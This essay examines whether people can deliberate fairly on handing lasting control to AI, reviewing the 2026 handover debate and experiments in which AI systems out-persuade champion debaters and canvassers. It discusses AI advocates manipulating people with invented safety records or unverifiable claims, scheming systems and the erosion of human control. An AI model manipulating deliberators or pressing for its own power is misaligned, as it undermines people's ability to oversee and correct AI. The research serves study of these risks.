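# Can humans deliberate fairly about AI succession when AI systems argue better than they do?

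## The question of handing the future to AI, and who argues it

AI succession means that AI systems take humanity's place, or take over control of the long-run future, whether or not humans survive. It could happen by force, by slow drift or by consent. A handover is succession by consent, in which humans choose to give AI systems lasting control. Lasting control distinguishes a handover from ordinary delegation, which can be reversed. A hospital that lets a model read its scans, or a ministry that lets one allocate grants, can change its mind next year.

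A choice of that size would call for a great deal of argument beforehand. AI systems, whose future powers are under discussion, already out-persuade champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments. A deliberator (anyone who hears the arguments on succession and has a say in the decision) might therefore hear the most convincing case from an AI system, from people who use one, or from an assistant that everybody took for neutral. Whether the deliberation can stay fair depends partly on how large AI's persuasive advantage is and where it comes from, and partly on what fairness requires.

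### Three positions

Some people welcome succession even if humans die out. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox's definition of AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would give it the world even if humans went extinct. The writer Ginevra Davis takes roughly this view in her essay *The Silicon Man*, which presents humans as the "bootloader", the small program that starts a larger one. Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, objects to the label. Torres argues that many people who accept the end of biological humanity reject AI successionism because they want the successors to be transformed versions of themselves, with minds uploaded to computers. A deliberator could therefore vote against "AI successionism" and still get a future without biological humans.

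A more common position, recently named "handoverism", has humans surviving, perhaps in great comfort, under AI control. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the essayist Scott Alexander's argument, which distinguishes handoverism from successionism by whose interests come first. A successionist would let AI rule even where that harms human interests, whereas a handoverist starts from human interests and concludes that aligned AI systems might serve them best if put in charge. Aligned systems are ones that reliably pursue the aims people intend for them. Alexander's "successionism" is narrower than succession as defined above, which includes handover because control passes to AI even though nobody dies.

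Others want humans to keep control. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman state this position most plainly in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026. They treat human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for postponing the choice through a "long reflection", a period in which humanity thinks for as long as it needs before making irreversible decisions about the future. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) places this period after people have reduced the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level, and before they commit to any particular grand future. Nobody would have to know the right answer today. People would only have to keep their options open, and a handover to AI would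 close off many of them. But the proposal depends heavily on the quality of the thinking. A long reflection helps if better arguments tend to win over time, but if the most skilful arguer tends to win, it gives that arguer more time to persuade people.

### The argument of autumn 2026

The closest thing so far to a real deliberation on handover took place in newsletters, in lecture halls and on news sites in the autumn of 2026. The most detailed philosophical case for handover had appeared that June in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued that AI should make most high-stakes decisions.

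Bentham's Bulldog's case for handing the future to AI starts by comparing AI with people as decision-makers. People have each of the virtues only to a limited degree, since evolution shaped them without regard to morality, whereas developers can build AI with moral aims in view. AI could also become much more intelligent than people and decide quickly enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog prefers AI systems that reason about ethics and revise their values to systems that preserve something close to present human values, because moral mistakes could make the future much worse. Totalism, a view in population ethics, holds that the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it. On critical-level views, an extra life adds value only if its welfare passes some threshold. If the best very large future according to totalism is full of lives just worth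 living, it may be actively bad according to critical-level views. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would hold less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steers by any moral theory would hold less than a tenth of that, or under one per cent of the best. These guesses will not persuade anyone who doubts that the value of futures can be compared on such a scale.

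The proposal comes with six conditions. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They should be good at philosophy, open to revising their values, stable in their preferences and intelligent enough for the decisions in question. They should also have a record of good decisions at lower stakes, after which people should spend a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

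Two of these conditions are vulnerable to persuasion. As one test of philosophical skill, Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AIs do philosophy better than the best humans. The philosophers would have to judge from the AIs' arguments, so a system that argued better than it reasoned could pass. During the consultation period, AI would be advising people on questions that include how much power to give AI. Bentham's Bulldog worries about the opposite failure, that people might not believe AIs that report correct moral answers, and the essay treats this as a reason not to leave humans in charge. A persuasive enough AI would overcome that disbelief whether or not its answers were correct.

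The essay offers several replies to the objection that all this disenfranchises people. One is that representative democracy is already a kind of handoff. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and none of the six conditions requires that people remain able to dismiss the AIs, which weakens the comparison. Another reply is that most of those with a stake in the future may be digital minds, so giving them political rights would extend the liberal tradition and would in time leave AIs making nearly all decisions. That argument depends on AIs having welfare that matters morally, and it adds another subject on which AI systems would be arguing about their own standing.

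Alexander's defence of the idea, *Against Against Handover*, followed in October. Parekh lists its five versions of AI control by their nicknames, Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reads Alexander as favouring the last, in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. The plan depends almost entirely on confirming that the AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts that people could ever do so. There is more reason for doubt if the AI helps to persuade them.

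Teslo's essay of November 11 did the most to bring the word "handoverism" to a wider audience. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found people there who treated the end of human control as settled. One of them, who builds AI at a large laboratory, told her he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other. She objects that even the optimistic version leaves no obvious place for democracy, and that nobody explains where most of humanity is supposed to give its consent. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some form of the view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. That figure is an impression from a few weeks of talking to people in and around the laboratories.

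Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had described the same mood in a lecture at Harvard in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. He urged his audience to reject it, and later published the lecture in a personal capacity as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). If he is right, many of the people closest to the technology have skipped the question of whether a handover would be good, which is what a deliberation would exist to answer. The belief that handover is inevitable makes its merits seem irrelevant, and can spread without anyone defending them.

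Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes weekly surveys of AI, is equally unhappy with handover and with its opponents. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the alternatives on offer either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most companies know that people do not want a handover, but have no better plan and hope that something democratic will turn up. He takes seriously the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to use aligned AIs to monitor and contain misaligned ones while humans stay in charge, but points out that even this needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. Mowshowitz and people like Altman therefore disagree less about whether human control is desirable than about whether it can survive superintelligence. Lay deliberators would find this factual question hard to settle without expert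 help.

The dispute reached the general news on November 25, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society, and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn life-critical and safety-critical cases over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what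 they think makes sense to reward in people. He had also said there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will, and insisting that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he would not let AI govern society, but said that giving it more autonomy in single tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, could save many lives. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want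 to ‘surrender human free will’*.

The distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible, but it leaves the boundary undefined. Driving a car is clearly a task, while deciding how to divide an economy's output looks much like governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and cites more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

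Much of this quarrel was over wording. "Surrendering free will", "handing off to wise decision-makers" and "letting AI do life-critical work" can describe some of the same arrangements, but people are likely to vote differently depending on which phrase they hear. Such influence is called framing, and it works through the choice of words, options and considerations, with or without open argument. Mowshowitz thought the Axios framing was uncharitable because AI already has some decision-making power whenever a programmer leaves a coding agent to run.

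Few people have taken part in the debate. Most of those named so far run AI companies, work for them or write newsletters about them. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley joined in on November 16 with a post telling people to learn the word "handoverism". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, is the only elected official among them. In an interview with Axios, he cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Several of the others have money at stake, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before Amodei's reply. Teslo observes that the rest of society has been quick to dismiss the subject. Williams says that handover is popular in some circles in San Francisco and Berkeley but extremely unpopular with the general public. If both are right, the people most likely to vote against handover are mostly absent while others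 work out the arguments for and against it.

### Early warnings about persuasion

The fear that AI might settle such arguments by skill alone is older than this debate. The computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a system that would let anyone enter a conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and get back the arguments most likely to convince that audience. He thought that once such systems existed, people could not join any discussion without putting their own values at risk.

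By 2020, writers on forums about AI risk were sorting the likely persuasion tools into programs that analyse an audience, feeds that choose what it reads, chatbots that talk to it, and coaches that privately advise a human persuader. They expected gradual change, with defences improving as well. Even so, a coach that made requests 30 per cent more likely to succeed would have serious effects in politics. It was also possible that the truth would have an advantage if every side had equally good tools, but the internet's record gave little reason to expect it.

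Sceptics argued that humans evolved among other humans who wanted to manipulate them, so nobody should expect strangers to change important beliefs in one short conversation, and political canvassing does seem to have small effects. The counter-argument, current by 2021, was that personal attention had always been scarce, but AI can give everyone as much conversation as a spouse or close friend does, and such people influence us far more than a leaflet does. Some of those who worried about this feared most for the long reflection, because developers might make AI obedient and harmless in a narrow sense while people still lacked the philosophical competence to reflect well alongside very persuasive machines. *Artificial Influence* (2023), by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, argues that highly persuasive AI, once it is everywhere, could contribute to humanity losing control of its own future.

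### Persuasive effect, asymmetry and manipulation

These warnings were mostly speculation. To test them, researchers usually measure the persuasive effect, which is the average change in agreement, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group that nobody tried to persuade. The persuader is whoever tries to change a view, and the persuadee is the person whose view the researchers measure.

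Suppose a researcher randomly divides 300 people into three groups of 100. The control group chats about something unrelated, the second group talks for ten minutes with a human who argues for handing control to AI, and the third talks for ten minutes with an AI that argues for the same thing. Everyone then rates the statement "Humanity should give AI systems lasting control over the long-run future". The average rating is 30 in the control group, 33 in the group that talked with the human, and 38 in the group that talked with the AI. The human's persuasive effect is 33 − 30 = 3 points and the AI's is 38 − 30 = 8. The comparison needs a control group because people's answers can change for reasons unrelated to the persuader.

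The 5-point gap between the two advocates would be evidence of a persuasive asymmetry, a lasting difference in how far two kinds of participant can move the same audience when they have equal access to it. One win by a brilliant speaker does not establish a lasting difference between kinds, and a campaign that reaches more people by buying more advertising has an advantage in access, which is a separate problem.

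An average shift of eight points among 100 people could mean that everyone moved up by 8, or that ten people moved up by 80 and the rest didn't move. If everyone above 50 votes for the handover, the even shift wins over only people who started just below 50, and there may be none. The concentrated shift could win ten votes. The average also doesn't show whether the change will last until next month.

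The size of a persuasive effect also doesn't show how the persuader achieved it. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. An AI advocate might gain its 8 points by setting out the case from virtue, intelligence and speed and answering each objection. It might gain the same 8 points by inventing a safety record for the systems that would take over, or by exploiting a lonely person's wish to please it. Only the last two methods are manipulation. Some cases are harder to classify. An advocate that says nothing false but omits every opposing consideration still gives people reasons they can inspect, though they can't inspect the ones it left out. Even without manipulation, an asymmetry might be unfair if one side's honest arguments are always better presented than the other's.

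### Advocate, tool and adviser

In the example, an AI argued openly for AI control. This is one of three roles an AI system can have in a deliberation on succession, and the asymmetry takes a different form in each. All three roles already have small precedents in the 2026 debate.

An AI can be an advocate in its own cause when it argues about how much power systems like itself should have, even if it doesn't want power. In *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), a blogger interviews Claude about what an AI would need in order to govern, and Claude treats the question as a job specification with four requirements. The asymmetry here is between AI and human speakers, and it is at least visible. Listeners know an AI is talking and can allow for its interest in the outcome, as they would with a candidate for office.

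An AI can also be the tool of human advocates on either side. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes sitting through a talk and realising that Claude had clearly written the words on every slide. When people argue this way, the important gap is between those with good tools and those without. If opponents of handover use the same model as its supporters, much of the advantage may cancel out, provided that the model argues both cases equally well. But access to the strongest models is unlikely to be equal, because the companies in this dispute own them, including some that, as Mills reports, certain employees consider too powerful ever to release. And a deliberator without AI help still faces two advocates who both argue better than any person in the room.

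An AI system can also act as a supposedly neutral adviser or drafter, which summarises the arguments, checks facts, or words the proposal that people will vote on. Mowshowitz vouched for the consistency of Amodei's public statements as far as "I or Opus" knew. Opus is a Claude model, so a product of Anthropic helped to check the record of Anthropic's chief executive. The check may well have been accurate, but readers could not see what Mowshowitz had asked or what the model had left out, and few would have thought of the exchange as persuasion.

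An adviser with little influence can still decide the outcome, because nobody is arguing against it. If the 8-point AI advocate faced an equally good opponent and their effects simply added, which is a crude assumption, the audience would end up where it began. But an adviser with a slight lean worth 2 points, consulted by everyone on both sides, would move the whole audience by 2 points. Listeners also have less reason to be on guard against an adviser, because it presents itself as a source of help.

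## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Until 2026 it was unclear whether AI systems could out-persuade skilled, strongly motivated human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November. They preregistered each experiment, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering comparison afterwards.

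### How the experiments worked

The researchers recruited persuadees through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and paid them about £12 an hour. In the first three experiments, each persuadee began by rating a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into one attitude score. The ten policies all concerned the UK and included keeping the monarchy, letting in more immigrants, legalising assisted suicide, banning social media for under-16s and backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. Every statement also mentioned a drawback. For example, persuadees rated keeping the monarchy "even if it costs taxpayers".

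Software then immediately matched each persuadee with a random partner, either an AI or a human arguing for the policy or, in the control group, ChatGPT-4o chatting about something unrelated to politics. The pair took turns typing messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the persuadee could stop after the second turn. Nobody told persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI. Afterwards, persuadees rated the policy again.

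The researchers estimated the persuasive effect with a statistical model that predicts a persuadee's final attitude from their initial attitude, the policy, the number of conversations they had already had, and the kind of partner. The model also accounts for some persuaders being more skilled than others in their group and some persuadees being easier to persuade.

Between 3.5 and 5 per cent of people matched with a persuader left without giving a final answer. In two of the experiments, they left less often when the persuader was an AI, which could distort the comparison if those who left human persuaders differed from those who stayed. AI's lead remained above zero when the researchers recalculated it under pessimistic assumptions about who had left.

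The team tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. In the policy experiments, it instructed all six to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier experiment with 19 models.

### AI's lead over each group

The researchers tried hard to give humans a fair chance. They began with ordinary Prolific workers, to match earlier research. To find the best amateurs, they then ran a four-round elimination tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 Prolific workers competed to persuade 2,634 other people. Roughly the top tenth went through to the main experiment. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and eleven continental champions. These debaters also chose the ten policies, voting for the ones they expected to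 argue most persuasively. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations each.

The four best performers in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. For each conversation, tournament winners and debaters also earned £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50. The debaters averaged about £8.50.

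| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
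| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's effect averaged 12.9 points. Talent and training clearly matter among humans, since the champions were nearly twice as persuasive as random laypeople. But the 3.6-point gap between laypeople and champions is smaller than the gap between champions and AI. The professional canvassers did slightly worse than amateurs who had won an online tournament, though the canvassers were working in typed chat and had no paid time for research.

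A group average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI's average in those experiments. Because each person had only a couple of dozen conversations, the researchers adjusted the individual estimates towards the group average, so the very best humans may be somewhat more persuasive than estimated. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would have produced if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI. AI was also more persuasive than the humans on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points.

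The researchers also counted how many people changed sides. AI converted 48 per cent of those who initially opposed the policy, while the human groups converted 24 to 34 per cent. If 70 out of 100 people oppose a proposal and none of the 30 supporters defects, an AI advocate with that conversion rate would win the vote comfortably, with 64 in favour. Human advocates would get between 47 and 54 votes, so they might lose.

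AI's lead was also largest among people who initially disagreed. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th, no doubt partly because people who already agree have less room to move. The lead was slightly larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th). Neither pattern is reassuring, because most people would come to a deliberation on handover sceptical and poorly informed.

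The fourth experiment measured donations of real money rather than opinions on a scale, because earlier research had found that the conversations that change attitudes most are not always the ones that change behaviour. The researchers worked with a fundraising firm, AppcoUK, whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Persuadees talked either with one of 18 of the firm's canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to explain concretely what a donation achieves. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. People who talked with the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than people who talked with the canvassers, or nearly 15p more each. The June version of the paper put the gap at 10.8 points, so its size depends somewhat on the analysis, but the AI was well ahead in both versions. Persuadees also rated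 the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, which is evidence against the idea that human warmth will make up for having fewer facts.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tried twice to close the gap. In one attempt, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They used a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and review their old conversations, each marked with how much the persuadee's opinion had changed. At any point in a transcript, they could ask what the AI would have written in their place.

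After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). They still trailed AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in their first experiment, so coaching may have closed up to a third of the gap. The table shows a gap of 4.6 points because it compares the debaters with AI's average over three experiments.

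In the other attempt, the researchers limited the AI's throughput, or how much text it produced in a given time, and changed nothing for the humans. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply averaging 54 words, while the unconstrained AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In the constrained condition, the researchers delayed each AI message by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average length of 51 words.

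The models were poor at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers corrected the target every day:

new target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

If a model had averaged 61 words per message when half the data had been collected, its target for the rest became (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words. Overlong messages early on therefore led to shorter ones later, and the overall average ended up close to the debaters'.

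When the AI was limited to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. In the same experiment, the unconstrained AI beat the constrained version by 4.2 points.

*gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, a blog post on the history of machine debaters, describes a more mixed picture, which depends on what counts as a fair comparison. The tie suggests that, word for word, AI systems argue about as well as the best humans after coaching. But outside an experiment, nobody has to make an AI wait a minute and a half before replying, so its speed will remain an advantage wherever the rules allow it.

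The format of the experiments made that advantage larger than it might be elsewhere. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaigner can normally paste in a prepared paragraph with the figures already checked. Typing also slowed the debaters, who produced about 34 words a minute, counting the time they spent reading and thinking, whereas people commonly speak at about 150. Champion debaters have spent years learning to pack arguments into speech, a skill they could not use here. An AI that spoke aloud would also need about two minutes to deliver one of its 294-word replies. The 4.6-point lead may therefore not carry over to a spoken debate, although none of this shows that humans would do as well as the AI in one.

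### Claim density and accuracy

The researchers attribute the persuasive advantage of more text to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. An automated system picked out these claims in every persuader's messages and searched the web to verify them. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the constrained AI about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 was associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40.

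Ratings from the people the AI tried to persuade fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed down, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. They rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human, but this evidently didn't help it much.

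The researchers also tested whether AI would still have an advantage if both sides made equally many claims. After they adjusted for the number of claims, no clear difference between AI and human persuaders remained. However, the adjustment has to cover a wide gap in claim counts. The paper reports that debaters made 54 per cent more claims after coaching, or about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies that they went from roughly three claims to between four and five. Hardly any human can have made 37, so the comparison depends on the relationship between claims and persuasion keeping the same shape across that gap.

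The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters fewer than five, yet they were equally persuasive. The AI gained 4.2 points when it went from 12 to 37 claims. At the same gain per doubling, the constrained AI should have beaten the debaters by more than three points. Perhaps skilled humans get more out of each claim by choosing the one that matters to the person in front of them. Or perhaps the number of claims partly stands in for other things in longer messages, such as explanations and full answers to objections. The researchers varied throughput directly, so the experiment is strong evidence that throughput causes AI's advantage. The evidence that throughput persuades through the number of claims is weaker, because nobody varied that number while holding length and speed constant.

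One rival explanation is that AI sounds more certain. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, after an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards particular quiz answers. People followed Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and the humans 59.9 per cent, and Claude's language expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for support for this explanation in their own conversations and did not find it.

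If facts are what persuade people, AI persuasion could leave them better informed, provided the facts are true. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Persuadees could not tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones, so a persuader loses little, at least within a single conversation, by adding a false claim to thirty true ones. Being informed and being deceived can feel much the same to the reader, which makes it hard to tell honest persuasion from manipulation during the conversation. A fact-checker could catch a wrong figure about the cost of the monarchy, but could not settle many of the claims that matter most for a handover, such as how a superintelligent system would behave after a century in charge.

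### The effects months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the persuadees back, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the third. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. About 15 per cent of AI's initial effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the humans', but the gap between them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and it covers only the people who accepted the invitation.

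Because the persuasive effect fades, AI's influence on a decision about succession would depend on when people vote. If they vote on the day they hear the arguments, nearly the whole effect counts, and a handover that can't be undone would outlast the opinions that produced it. If they vote again after some months without further persuasion, most of AI's advantage should have gone. But there would probably be further persuasion, since someone who talks with an AI every day can hear the case for handover many times. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversation as a subject for future research. The quiz experiment suggests its effect may have limits, because people went along with Claude less as the questions went on, while the humans' influence held up. However, the experiment used a sequence of ten questions and the persuader was often pushing a wrong answer, so people may be slower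 to lose faith in an adviser who is usually right.

### Strangers, paid participants and familiar issues

All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a union official or a priest starts with trust that no debater could build in 14 minutes, and the experiments can't show how AI would compare with them. The people being persuaded were also paid for their attention. Outside a paid study, many would have closed the window if a stranger had sent them 294 words about the state pension age. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, both doubt that AI's advantage has carried over outside the laboratory so far.

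Part of this criticism does not apply to deliberations, whose participants have agreed to sit and listen, often for pay. The experiments therefore resemble a citizens' assembly more than an election campaign.

The ten policies are a poorer match for AI succession. British adults have heard about immigration and the monarchy all their lives, and both subjects have plenty of statistics to cite. Handing control to AI is a new question for most people. Since AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about an issue, it might be even larger on succession. But if the lead comes from citing facts, it might be smaller on a subject with few established facts. No experiment has yet measured which effect is larger.

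### Why earlier comparisons found parity

Before 2026, comparisons of AI with human persuaders usually concluded that the two were about equally persuasive. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), a meta-analysis, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. It found that AI was as persuasive as humans overall, but less effective at changing what people intended to do. The paper appeared in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and counts virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors as AI, so very little of its evidence can concern systems able to hold an argument for 14 minutes.

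*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with 17,422 participants in total. The studies used different scales, so the meta-analysis converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. For example, if attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point lead is a g of 0.2. The pooled result was 0.02 in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so it was indistinguishable from zero.

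The average hides large differences among the seven studies. Their models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation. One of the studies was the quiz experiment, in which Claude won clearly. When the researchers analysed model, format and subject together, AI did about half a standard deviation better against people in live conversation than in single messages. They warn against relying on this result because twelve comparisons are too few to separate the effects of so many factors. The same analysis makes GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

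Tadepalli attributes the change since then to format and model, because the newest studies put frontier models into live conversation. That probably explains most of the change, but conversation alone isn't enough. The combined analysis's figures for Claude 3.x models in live political conversation add up to near parity with humans (0.442 − 0.221 − 0.236 = −0.015). Hackenburg and colleagues used mostly newer models and also told every model to use the strategy that had worked best before. Without such instructions, a model may leave out most of the facts it could use. This comparison may therefore have come closer than earlier ones to measuring how persuasive AI can be.

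AI had already begun to outperform professionals at writing single persuasive messages. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues showed 4,955 Americans messages on vaccine mandates, election rigging and deportation, written either by GPT-4 or by political consultants. Plain GPT-4 messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against one. The advantage came mainly from messages for positions associated with the political right, such as the claim that US elections are rigged. For positions associated with the left, GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive. An AI's lead over human experts can therefore depend on which position it argues for.

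A newer analysis leaves the average unsettled. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, built a team of AI agents that carries out meta-analyses by itself and gave it the same question. It pooled 20 results from eight studies and estimated g at 0.143, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on the 2025 analysis, consider the two results broadly similar. But the intervals overlap only slightly, and only the earlier one includes zero, so the new analysis finds AI more persuasive where the 2025 analysis found no clear difference. The system had also wrongly included a study of which messages people prefer rather than which ones persuade them.

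*This House Debates AI* (2026) also found near-parity, in a format closer to formal debate. A language model faced human experts in Oxford-style debates, and five raters judged each debate without knowing who was who. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

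These raters saw both sides of each debate. A persuadee in the UK policy conversations heard from only one partner, who could leave out whatever didn't help, and no opponent was there to challenge the AI's 37 claims. People deliberating on a handover would normally hear from both supporters and opponents, and an able human opponent may reduce the advantage AI has when it speaks alone. The size of that reduction is uncertain, because no experiment has yet put a fast, fact-heavy AI and a champion debater in front of the same persuadee and measured which way that person's opinion moved.

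## What makes a chatbot persuasive: the 19-model experiment and the test of tailoring

The instruction to rely on information, which the AI systems followed against champion debaters, came from a larger study of what makes one AI more persuasive than another. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. All the persuaders were AI models. Each model argued for an assigned position in a typed conversation of two to ten turns, and the participant rated the position before and after.

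Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, and the gap for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The researchers varied the model's size, the training it received after its initial training, the strategy in its instructions, and the information it had about the person it was trying to persuade.

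| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
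| Personal data about the persuadee | 0.4 |

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same conversational training. The bigger models were reliably more persuasive. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size predicted little about persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equally large, yet the newer one was ahead by more than the 3.2 points that the study's results would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

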